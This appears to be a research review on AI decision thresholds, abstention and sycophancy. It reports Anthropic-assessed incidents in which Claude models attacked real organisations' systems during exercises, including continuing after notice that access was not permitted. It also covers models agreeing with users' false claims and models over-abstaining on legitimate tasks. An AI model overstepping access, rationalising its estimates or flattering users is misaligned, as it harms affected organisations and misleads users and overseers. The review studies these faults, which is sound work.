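|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | −0.13 | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | −0.47 | 91% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | −0.49 | 87% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | −0.76 | 92% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | −0.56 | 94% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | −0.01 | 81% | 20% |

GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4 at telling the two kinds of task apart, but it also acts more readily, so it goes ahead wrongly more often. With GPT-5.4's criterion, it would have gone ahead wrongly about 22% of the time instead of 34%.

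This matters more when mistakes carry a larger penalty. With equal numbers of both kinds of task and a penalty of 3, the best criterion for GPT-5.5 is ln(3) / 1.78, or +0.62. With that criterion, it would score about 41 points on 100 tasks of each kind, compared with about −10 with its actual criterion.

The newer DeepSeek model has almost the same sensitivity as the older one, but its criterion has moved 0.27 towards acting. Liu and colleagues say they would expect this from training that rewards action. They didn't test that explanation, and the same shift would appear if the newer model more often overestimated its chance of having understood the request.

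These calculations also count an agent as "going ahead" when it stops without telling the user about a problem, because the measure uses only the agent's final reply. Such silent stops made up about 18% of runs in which an agent should have abstained. They were about equally common in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and only slightly more common in the newer DeepSeek model than in the older one, so they can't explain either shift.

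Agents should usually need more certainty before changing something than before writing a report. Yet on tasks where they should have declined or asked, they did so in 63% of replies when the task would change something and 62% when it only involved providing information. If their estimates were similar for both kinds of task, their thresholds hardly changed with the stakes. Wang and colleagues found similarly little response when they raised the penalty in RiskEval.

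In some tasks, the warning that the agent should stop appears only after it has started using its tools. In 74% of failures on these tasks, the agent had received the warning. In another 23% it never found the warning, and in the remaining 3% it acted before the warning could appear. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from not acting on warnings rather than not knowing about them.

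An agent can receive a warning without understanding it. One set of location records placed a user at two points about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes, which is impossible on foot. Several models relied on a checking tool that examined only the times, or invented an explanation for the gap. They wrongly believed the records were reliable. By contrast, GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and then revealed the document's contents anyway, which looks more like a faulty decision rule.

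Liu and colleagues also added a strict instruction to check each request and refuse or ask if a check failed. For Claude Opus 4.7, the instruction moved c from −0.01 to +0.65 (signs reversed, as in the table) but hardly changed d′. The model abstained on 41% of the tasks it should have carried out, and the share of pairs it passed fell from 59.1% to 51.2%.

For Gemini 3 Flash, which had acted much too readily, the same instruction raised the pass rate from 40.1% to 62.9%. It also raised d′ from 1.49 to 1.90, perhaps because it told the model which problems to look for. The instruction seems to have changed Claude's criterion without improving its judgement, but to have improved both in Gemini.

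### When a test reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The relevant estimate is the chance that a target belonged to the exercise and that the model had permission to attack it. Abstaining would have meant leaving the target alone.

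Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents in July. The company said then that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The September assessment says this claim relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

The later assessment identifies two faults. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, which is a failure of belief. *Recklessness* means continuing a task even when doing so could cause harm, which is a failure of the decision rule. To investigate them, Anthropic replayed parts of three incidents with edited evidence and counted how often each model continued.

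| Model | Change made in the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | its reasoning began by stating that the setting was real | it backed off every time, compared with 5.5% without the change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | more evidence that the target was a real business | almost no change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | a notice that access was not permitted | it continued to interact with the target 23% of the time, down from 69% |
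| Claude Mythos 5 | more evidence that the setting was real | no clear change in its actions |
| Claude Mythos 5 | an unambiguous statement that the system was real | it abandoned its original route every time |

The internal research model's actions largely followed its stated belief, which suggests that its estimate was faulty. While deciding whether the setting was real, it treated 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system. A separate copy saw the same evidence one piece at a time and judged 66% of it that way. The replay does not test belief alone, though, because even a neutral sentence at the start of the model's reasoning raised the rate of backing off to 14%.

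Claude Opus 4.7 already recognised that its target was a real company. When researchers asked follow-up questions, it said so 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. Evidence that the company was real couldn't correct its mistaken belief about permission. When asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that it didn't. It could have asked itself those questions before acting, so its failure to check also points to recklessness.

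Claude Mythos 5 shows stronger signs of both faults. Separate copies judged 79% of its tool outputs to be evidence of a real system, but its reasoning during the incident clearly reached that judgment for only 1% of its actions, so its interpretation of the evidence was biased. Its decision rule was apparently faulty too. In one replay, extra evidence raised how often it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. An unambiguous statement did stop it from using its original route, so it may have had a very low threshold for acting rather than ignoring its estimate altogether.

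Even Mythos 5's own estimate didn't justify its actions. In one follow-up, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. At those odds, acting is justified only if the harm of entering a real organisation's systems is at most 19 times the benefit of solving an exercise, and the harm is far greater than that. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, or less, and replied that it would carry on.

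That revision suggests the decision may have influenced the estimate, as Kumaran suspected in simpler tests. If an agent's drive to finish a task makes it read evidence more favourably, correcting one belief may not stop it for long. When researchers gave the internal research model unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it left them alone but always started looking for simulated ones.

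In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model wrote that at least part of the setting was fake. That was correct in these tests, so they can't show how often the models would wrongly believe the same about a real setting.

The evidence from the original incidents is also limited. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results, and its replays often began after the original model had behaved badly. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

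Researchers could separate the two faults more directly with a replay that gives the model the odds, as in the test of Systems X and Y. They would return to a point before the first harmful action and state the probability that the target was part of the exercise and that the model had permission to attack it. They would vary this probability between runs, using 0%, 50%, 90%, 99% and 100%, and check that the model accepted each figure as its own estimate.

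Suppose the stakes require near-certainty. If the model stops at 90% but went ahead in the original incident, a mistaken estimate probably explains the incident. If it goes ahead at 50% but stops at 0%, its threshold is far too low. If it goes ahead at every figure, including 0%, it isn't using the estimate at all.

The probability would have to come right before the decision in every run. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could attack, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns followed it.

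## Why do models agree with users who are wrong?

A visitor tells a museum's AI assistant that a painter was born in 1856. The assistant would have answered 1853 if the visitor hadn't suggested a date, but it replies that the visitor is right.

The assistant may have treated the visitor's remark as strong evidence and so raised its estimate for 1856 above its threshold for agreeing. On this *evidence account* of sycophancy, the fault is in the assistant's belief, because a stranger's unsupported remark should have raised the estimate by less. On the *compliance account*, the estimate stayed low and the assistant agreed anyway, so the fault is in its decision rule. Either the assistant needs less certainty to agree with a user than to state a fact unprompted, or its estimate has no effect on whether it agrees.

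Researchers have mostly favoured the compliance account. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that this view overstates the role of the user's approval.

### What each account predicts

| Change to the test | Evidence account | Compliance account |
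|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the user makes the claim | the model still tends to adopt it, more often if the source seems reliable | the model has much less reason to agree |
| Only an outside grader sees the answer | agreement stays the same | agreement falls |
| The claim is true instead of false | the model's estimate rises towards the claim in both cases | the model agrees in both cases, but its estimate still separates true claims from false ones |

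In one version of the compliance account, training may leave a model with a habit of endorsing any answer suggested in the prompt, regardless of who suggested it or who is watching. This habit is harder to detect because the model would behave as the evidence account predicts in the first two tests. Only reading the model's estimate could expose it.

### Changing the source

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option, and attributed that endorsement to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a reference work or several independent sources.

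The models adopted false claims from every kind of source. They followed the user more often than they followed an acquaintance, but a credible source influenced them far more than the user did. They followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. In another test, the user and a more trustworthy source gave different wrong answers. When models changed their answer, they switched to the source's answer more often than the user's, which is hard to explain if they agree only to please the user.

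Older and smaller models behaved differently. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025; not the RiskEval team) tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters each. When the user said "I believe the right answer is" and named a wrong option, the models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average. This average somewhat overstates sycophancy because it includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway.

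In these models, the user's claimed expertise changed the agreement rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. If the user's belief had served as evidence, the models should have agreed more with a professor than with a beginner. Grammatical person had a larger effect, with "I believe" producing 13.6% more agreement on average than "they believe". Both results fit the compliance account better. In both studies, the prompt was the only evidence of anyone's expertise, so the contrast between them may come from the models themselves.

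### Changing the audience

Shapira and colleagues also told models either that the user would see the answer and could reply or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

To test whether the models had overlooked the instruction about the audience, the researchers had them choose between two options, RELAY and SAFE. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4, so the best choice depended on the audience. This task and a set of comprehension questions confirmed that the models understood the audience and could act on it.

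The result is evidence against calculated flattery, but it is less informative about habit. Both prompts stated that only factual correctness affected the score, so a model that flattered users to earn approval had no reason to flatter them in either condition. The models still followed the false claims, as they would if they overrated the claims or had a fixed habit of agreeing.

Another result from the same study fits the evidence account badly. Shapira and colleagues tested how two small open models responded when users expressed a belief or doubt, and when they expressed a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by an option. Llama-3.1-8B gave up a right answer 57% of the time after a belief or doubt and 58% after a wish. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 51% and 74%. A user's wish is not evidence about which answer is correct, although some of these messages could be read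 as instructions.

### How far should an opinion move an estimate?

A user's opinion can be real evidence, so a model that changes its answer in response isn't always being sycophantic. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares three conditions. The model sees the evidence alone, the same evidence with a third party's opinion, or the same evidence with the user's opinion. If the user's opinion shifts the answer more than the third party's does, the extra shift comes from the opinion being the user's.

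They measure shifts in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds:

user effect = ln[p(user) / (1 − p(user))] − ln[p(third party) / (1 − p(third party))]

They also calculate what the model ought to conclude from the evidence, using its own stated probabilities and Bayes' rule. In an invented example, a model gives a negotiation a 50% chance of ending in a deal. It then learns that one side has made a concession, which it considers 60% likely if a deal is coming and 30% likely if not. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a deal is now

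(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 67%

| What the prompt adds | Model's stated chance of a deal | Log odds | Distance from 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concession | 70% | 0.85 | 3 points |
| The concession, and "Emma believes there will be a deal" | 75% | 1.10 | 8 points |
| The concession, and "I believe there will be a deal" | 80% | 1.39 | 13 points |

Emma's opinion adds 0.25 to the log odds, and the user's opinion adds a further 0.29.

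Atwell and colleagues ran this comparison on forecasts of conversations and on moral and cultural judgements. Every model moved further for the user than for the third party. The user effect was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.62 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. An effect of 0.08 would raise a probability of 60% to 62%, and an effect of 0.62 would raise it to 74%. Most of GPT-4o-mini's total shift came from the third party's opinion, as the evidence account would predict, while all of the Llama model's shift came from the user's.

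The Bayesian standard accounts for the concession but not for the user's opinion. If users are twice as likely to predict a deal when one is coming as when one isn't, the user's prediction should double the odds from 2 to 4, which raises the probability from 67% to 80%. The distance from 67% therefore doesn't show that the model gave the user too much weight. The comparison with Emma is more informative, though a model could have good reason to trust the user more than a stranger it knows only by first name.

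Atwell and colleagues found that user opinions increased a model's error when it had already updated too much on the evidence, and usually reduced the error when it had updated too little. The increase was guaranteed because they looked only at cases in which the opinion raised the model's probability, and raising a probability that is already too high always increases the error. Separating the two groups is still useful because their effects can cancel in the overall error. GPT-4o-mini's error rose by about 10 points in the first group and fell by about 10 in the second, while its overall error hardly changed.

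This method alone can't distinguish between the evidence and compliance accounts. A model might state 80% because it now expects a deal, or because it avoids contradicting the user. Atwell and colleagues accept this limit and treat stated probabilities as commitments in the model's output, not as measurements of its internal state.

### A challenge without an answer

Users often object without proposing a better answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the objection from the proposed answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly, and then received one of several follow-up messages.

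| User's follow-up | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer was correct | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong, without proposing another | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

The model corrected 70% of its errors when the user stated the right answer, and abandoned 65% of its correct answers when the user stated a wrong one. It was therefore almost as easy to mislead as to correct. A wrong answer was less persuasive when the user also explicitly objected to the model's answer, which is odd if the model agrees in order to placate dissatisfied users.

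A model's change of answer is harder to explain as a response to evidence when the user objects without naming an alternative. Qwen gave up 60% of its right answers after such an objection. For example, a model might give its answer a 60% chance of being right and the best alternative 10%. If users are three times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, the objection should lower the first figure to 33% and raise the second to 17%. The model might now hedge, but its original answer is still the better choice. The alternative becomes more likely than the original only if users are more than six times as likely to object to a wrong answer.

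Tran also had Qwen judge whether its current answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". When an objection that included a wrong answer made the model abandon a right one, that probability fell by 0.85 on average. The model apparently adopted answers it rated as almost certainly false. This is the most direct support for the compliance account in any of these studies, but it comes from one small model and only 30 changed answers. The rating also reflects the model's updated estimate only if it takes the user's claim into account.

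A probe gave a different result in the same conversations. Tran trained it to predict whether Qwen's first answers were correct, then applied it unchanged after the user replied. Its score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to a right one. After the user objected and proposed wrong answers, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Its score now followed the answer the model settled on more than the truth. On questions left out of the probe's training, this pattern held clearly only in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A probe that detects correctness before a user objects may therefore measure something else afterwards.

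### Does the model still represent the right answer?

If a model agrees with a wrong user without changing its own belief, the right answer should still be represented somewhere in its activations. Researchers have looked for it in several ways.

Wang and colleagues used a "logit lens", which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations to show which answer it favours at each layer. Without a user opinion, Llama-3.1-8B came to prefer the right answer in its middle and later layers. With a wrong opinion in the prompt, it turned towards the user's answer at about layer 19 and never developed a strong preference for the right one. Despite the study's title, this looks more like failing to settle on the right answer than overriding it, which fits the evidence account.

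In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the prompt included the user's opinion. They copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, layer by layer, to see when this restored the right answer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to influence the answer around layer 12, but the model didn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. A small set of *attention heads*, components that move information between tokens, carried the opinion in the earlier layers, and later heads retrieved the answer. When the user gave no opinion, probes could read the right answer from these later heads, but when the user suggested a wrong answer, the probes read that one instead. Switching off the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely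 affected accuracy on ordinary questions. The opinion therefore seems to bias the model before it has retrieved an answer.

When users made only a bare objection, such as "Are you sure?", the models used a largely different set of heads. Several of these heads strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress it. This looks more like compliance, but the original answer was already in the conversation, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that the model still considered it likely. These results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may work differently.

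*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the strongest case for the compliance account, concluding that models register the user's error and agree anyway. In twelve open models, many of the attention heads that responded most to whether an isolated statement was false also responded most to whether a user's opinion was wrong. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy in judging statements (69% before, 70% after).

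The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that the decision to agree uses the heads' signal. Agreement rose when Pandey silenced the heads, so their signal must normally restrain it. When Gemma gave in, the signal may have been too weak, which would be a fault of belief, or the threshold for agreeing may have been too low. The heads were identified by comparing right opinions with wrong ones, not cases where Gemma resisted with cases where it gave in. Gemma could also judge statements equally well without these heads, so they are probably not the only source of its estimate.

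Pandey's comparison of two Llama releases is better evidence for a fault in the decision rule. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base model but different later training. The sycophancy rate fell from 39% in the older release to 3.5% in the newer one, while the overlap between the two sets of heads fell only from 57 to 51 of the top 72. The change in training apparently reduced sycophancy without removing the signal, though it could still have changed the signal's effect on the answer.

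*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two looked almost the same, and the activations reflected only that the model was agreeing. In the middle layers, a simple classifier separated them with an AUROC above 0.97. Steering could also increase agreement with false claims while hardly affecting agreement with true ones. However, the questions were very easy, such as 18 − 12, and without steering the model almost never accepted a false claim. The result shows that the model can distinguish endorsing a false sum from endorsing a true one, but not what happens inside a model that accepts false claims without being steered.

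The internal findings also differ between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that the internal representations of agreement on facts and agreement on opinions overlap more in Gemma-3-12B than in Llama-3.1-8B.

A surviving trace of the right answer is compatible with both accounts. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The trace may also record what the model would have answered before the user spoke, even if its estimate has since changed. The trace supports the compliance account only if it is the model's estimate after the user's claim, in cases where the model gave in, and if changing it affects the decision.

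Researchers could check this by reading the trace while varying the stated reliability of the source. If the signal against a claim weakened as the stated reliability rose, the signal would be behaving like an updated estimate. Researchers could then test whether it still pointed against ordinary users' claims when the model agreed with them. If the signal never changed, it would more likely be a record of the original answer.

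### Resistance or stubbornness?

A model that never changes its answer scores perfectly on any test that contains only false claims, but it would also ignore every correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore measured how often models adopted a position that contradicted their first answer. On half the questions, the model's first answer was right and the new position was wrong, and on the other half the reverse was true.

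| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the user's position | 21% | 78% |
| Adopted a credible source's position | 27% | 98% |

Opus looks much less sycophantic on the first row alone, but it also kept its answer against experts, textbooks and tool results in nearly three quarters of cases, and half of those sources were right. In signal detection terms, we can count adopting a credible source's position as a hit and adopting an unsupported user's position as a false alarm. Then d′ (how well the model tells the two apart) is about 0.2 for Opus and 1.3 for Sonnet, and c (how reluctant it is to change its answer) is about +0.7 for Opus and −1.4 for Sonnet. Opus gives in less because it takes more to change its answer, not because it is better at telling good support from bad.

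Opus may be more certain of its answers, and a model that is almost certain should need stronger evidence than a textbook's claim to change its answer. But on the questions Opus got wrong, that certainty would itself be a biased estimate.

Comparisons within a single model avoid this problem. Shapira and colleagues added prompts that warned models about deferring to the user but didn't mention other sources. Models then adopted fewer positions from the user, but also fewer from credible sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models.

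To see whether the two behaviours share internal machinery, the researchers removed a few of the weights that supported sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss ℓ on sycophantic answers, where a higher loss makes those answers less likely:

predicted change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks, then set 1,000 of the model's billions of other weights to zero, choosing those with the strongest predicted effect. The share of answers that changed under user influence fell from 57% to 38% in Llama and from 51% to 29% in Qwen, while performance on most general tasks stayed close to the original. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

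Removing the weights also made models less responsive to good evidence. The table shows how much an assertion changed the log odds of the asserted answer before and after the removal.

| Assertion | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
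| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the useful effect of a reliable correction fell by 53%, while the effect of a user's mistake fell by 35%. The result was better in Qwen, where the effect of a correction fell by 25% and the effect of a mistake fell by 42%.

In the original figures, a user's bare assertion shifted Llama's log-odds by 5.59, which multiplies the odds by about 270. A source that answers four-option questions correctly 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly would pick any given wrong answer about 3% of the time, so its word justifies multiplying the odds by only 27. The user's assertion therefore moved Llama much further than even that source should have. But these are raw output probabilities, which tend to be too extreme, and a habit of repeating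 the user's answer would raise them as much as a real change in the estimate.

When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy. The two behaviours therefore rely on some, but not all, of the same weights. The shared weights might help the model evaluate claims, as the evidence account suggests, or just help it repeat an answer named in the prompt.

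In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented Llama-3-8B with both sides of 25 topics, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". On some matters of taste, the model agreed with both sides, telling one user that cats are better than dogs and another the opposite. Those answers can't both have reflected a stable preference.

Buchan then steered the model towards disagreement, using the average difference between its activations when it disagreed and when it agreed. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%. But agreement with well-established facts also fell by 20%, so the model became less willing to confirm that the Earth is round or that vaccines don't cause autism.

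Buchan compared sycophantic and factual statements that the model had accepted about equally often before steering. With steering, agreement fell by 89% for the sycophantic statements and 14% for the factual ones, a difference that a uniform push towards "no" can't fully explain. The model's activations also differed between the two kinds of agreement, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both, so it could not target sycophancy alone.

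Buchan found the damage only by also testing the model with users who were right. A test using only false factual claims would have missed it. The model accepted fewer than 6% of those claims even before steering, so there was almost no sycophancy about facts to remove.

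## Which repair fits which fault?

Suppose a system is given 1,000 questions, with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, so it should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 75%. Its estimates of that chance are too high and its threshold is only 40%, so it answers every question.

| Questions | True chance of being right | Estimate | Score from answering them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90% | 95% | +240 |
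| 300 | 60% | 80% | −180 |
| 300 | 30% | 50% | −540 |

The total is −480. If a developer corrects only the threshold, the system stops answering the last group, whose estimate of 50% is now below the threshold, and the score rises to 60. If the developer corrects only the estimates, the system stops answering the same group, because 30% is below even the old threshold, and the score is again 60. If the developer corrects both, the system also stops answering the middle group, and the score rises to 240.

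The two corrections together gain 720 points. Either one alone recovers the 540 points lost on the last group, but recovering the 180 points lost on the middle group takes both. The first correction therefore adds 540 points, whichever it is, so a claim that the threshold caused 75% of the loss depends on correcting the threshold first. Averaging over both orders would assign half the loss to each fault, but it would obscure this difference between the groups.

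A developer could also reach 240 by leaving the estimates unchanged and raising the threshold to 85%. That works only at this penalty. If the penalty fell to 1, the middle group would be worth answering, but the system would still withhold those answers.

Even with both faults corrected, the system gives 40 wrong answers and withholds 270 right ones. If it could perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, it would score 630. The missing 390 points come from poor discrimination, which neither correction improves.

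### What each repair should change

| Fault | Repairs | Sign that the repair worked |
|---|---|---|
| Poor discrimination | more knowledge, retrieval, checking, training on outcomes | AUROC of the estimates rises |
| Biased estimate | recalibration against outcomes | calibration error falls, AUROC stays the same |
| Misplaced threshold | stated costs, an external rule, steering, training on the decision | c of the actions moves, d′ stays the same |
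| Estimate not used | a step that makes the system consult its estimate | d′ of the actions rises, AUROC of the estimates stays the same |

Giving a model more knowledge doesn't always reduce its wrong answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open models on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The documents raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 22.7% to 38.6% and cut its wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because it abstained less often.

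Recalibration replaces each estimate with the success rate of past cases that had the same estimate. Applying a single correction to all cases leaves their ranking unchanged, but separate corrections for different subjects can improve it. For example, the model that gave every answer 70% confidence was right on 90% of history questions and 50% of science questions. Correcting each subject separately raises its AUROC from 0.5 to 0.74, because history answers now rank above science answers.

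The same example shows why a correction may fail on new questions, since a correction fitted to history questions would be badly wrong about science. Moon encountered this problem with an external rule. In a fresh conversation, small open models judged whether their own answers were correct, and Moon used questions with known outcomes to recalibrate the probability they gave to "correct". A program then withheld any answer whose estimate fell below the threshold. Under such a rule, raising the threshold can never increase the number of questions answered, whereas the models sometimes answered more when they made the choice themselves.

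When Moon calibrated the rule on the questions it would face, the rule clearly beat the prompt with the "I abstain" line at a 50% threshold, but its advantage at 75% was uncertain. The rule did worse than that prompt at 75% when Moon calibrated it on one question set and applied it to another. The external rule that recovered utility in Wang and colleagues' RiskEval could also perform poorly if a developer recalibrated its inputs on the wrong kind of question.

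### Moving the criterion

Dong and colleagues tried to change how readily models act without changing how well they judge. They trained a probe to predict a model's own "Yes" and "No" answers on FLIPACT from its activations, then added the probe's direction to the activations while the model answered When2Call questions. For each model, they chose the strength that made it act most readily while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value.

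| Model | c before steering | c after steering | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b | +0.78 | +0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (2501) | +0.39 | −0.13 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.18 | −0.32 | −2.2 |
| phi-4 | −0.30 | −0.33 | −3.8 |

All five models shifted towards acting, but phi-4's shift was tiny and disappeared when the researchers chose the strength on half of the examples and measured the effect on the other half. Of 16 models, 11 shifted significantly towards acting. Only four had shifts that clearly exceeded those from random directions and also persisted after the researchers removed directions linked to refusal, sycophancy and engagement.

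Steering has to run every time the model does. To make the change permanent, Dong and colleagues used distillation, training each model to imitate the outputs of a steered copy of itself. For comparison, they also trained the same models on the correct answers. The next table shows sensitivity (a) and accuracy on FLIPACT questions that neither kind of training used.

| Model | Before | After distillation | After training on correct answers |
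|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, 60% | 0.55, 64% | 1.09, 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, 65% | 0.73, 70% | 1.22, 83% |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36, 59% | 0.35, 61% | 1.56, 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59, 59% | 0.42, 62% | 1.16, 79% |

Distillation moved the criterion a long way, for example from +2.33 to −2.11 in Qwen3-8B, without a significant change in sensitivity. The data rule out anything more than a small change in sensitivity for two of the models, but are too noisy to rule out a larger one for Qwen3-8B and Mistral.

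Accuracy rose by one to five points because all four models started out too reluctant to act. On other benchmarks, the same shift raised balanced accuracy by up to six points for models that started out too reluctant, and usually lowered it or left it about the same for models that started out too ready to act. The largest drop, about ten points, was for Mistral on When2Tool. It already acted almost every time it should, so acting more could add little except false alarms.

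A developer therefore needs to know which way a model errs on a given task. Across five models and five benchmarks, steering towards acting lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of the 25 model-benchmark pairs. When Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples to choose the direction and strength of steering for each pair, only one got worse. On benchmarks with a fixed set of answer words, adding a constant to the score of one word worked about as well as steering.

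Most of the distilled shift on FLIPACT reversed when "No" meant act, so the training had mainly strengthened a bias towards "Yes". Something else carried over too, because on two benchmarks without Yes/No answers, the two models tested shifted further than copies trained only to favour "Yes". Even on those benchmarks, c can't distinguish a lower threshold from a higher estimate that acting is right.

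Training on the correct answers improved discrimination on FLIPACT and raised accuracy there by 17 to 24 points. On other benchmarks, d′ rose in some models and fell in others, and training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size. The models had learned to judge FLIPACT's kind of question better without getting better at judging in general when action is warranted.

### Training the decision itself

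DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to decide when to escalate a case to a human. Each training example spelled out the calculation. The model converted the accuracy given in the prompt to an error rate, multiplied it by how many times worse an error was than an escalation, and escalated if the result was above 1. At 80% accuracy, with an error four times as bad as an escalation, the result is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the model should act.

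The training used three of the four main datasets and six cost ratios from 2 to 50. Afterwards the model made the best choice essentially every time, including on film ratings, which it had not seen in training. The only reported error occurred when acting and escalating cost the same.

When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model got about 84% of decisions right on the two datasets they tested. It kept following the template but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 50, the best threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads the model to escalate, which is nearly always right. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the exact figure matters, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Its arithmetic was still right, which suggests that the training had repaired the decision rule but the model still lacked a sound accuracy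 estimate to use in it.

Moon's experiments show how much harder the task is when a model must supply its own estimate. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold, but the model didn't consistently follow thresholds that weren't in its training data. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less as the threshold rose, but its decisions still often differed from the rule used to train it.

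Aggarwal trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to recognise when nobody could know the answer. Most of the 540 training cases were about dice, coins, jars and timers, and none involved financial markets. Half of the unanswerable cases came with a panel of useless indicators. Each of these was paired with a case whose panel settled the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining to answer whenever it saw a panel.

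Afterwards, the smaller model answered none of the 40 original market questions at any level of evidence, while the 12 larger models had answered 54.0% with a full panel. It still answered questions that the panel could settle. In six independent training runs, it also learned to separate answerable from unanswerable questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, though its success varied between runs.

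The unanswerable questions in those tests all concerned future events, so the model might simply have learned to decline any question about the future. Aggarwal checked this with answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and unanswerable questions about the present, such as what number is showing on a die that someone has already rolled and covered. The model declined all 54 unanswerable questions about the present and none of the 48 answerable questions about the future.

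The training held up when the reply format left room to reason. Under two such formats, all 528 replies contained some reasoning. A third format required only a decision and a probability, and none of its 288 replies contained any reasoning. Under that format, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, depending on the run. On unanswerable questions, the model often requested a web search that couldn't help. In two of the four runs with a slightly smaller training set, it answered all the cryptocurrency and weather questions whose answers nobody could predict. The formats were tested on different sets of questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference, but a change of subject shouldn't have made the answerable questions so much harder.

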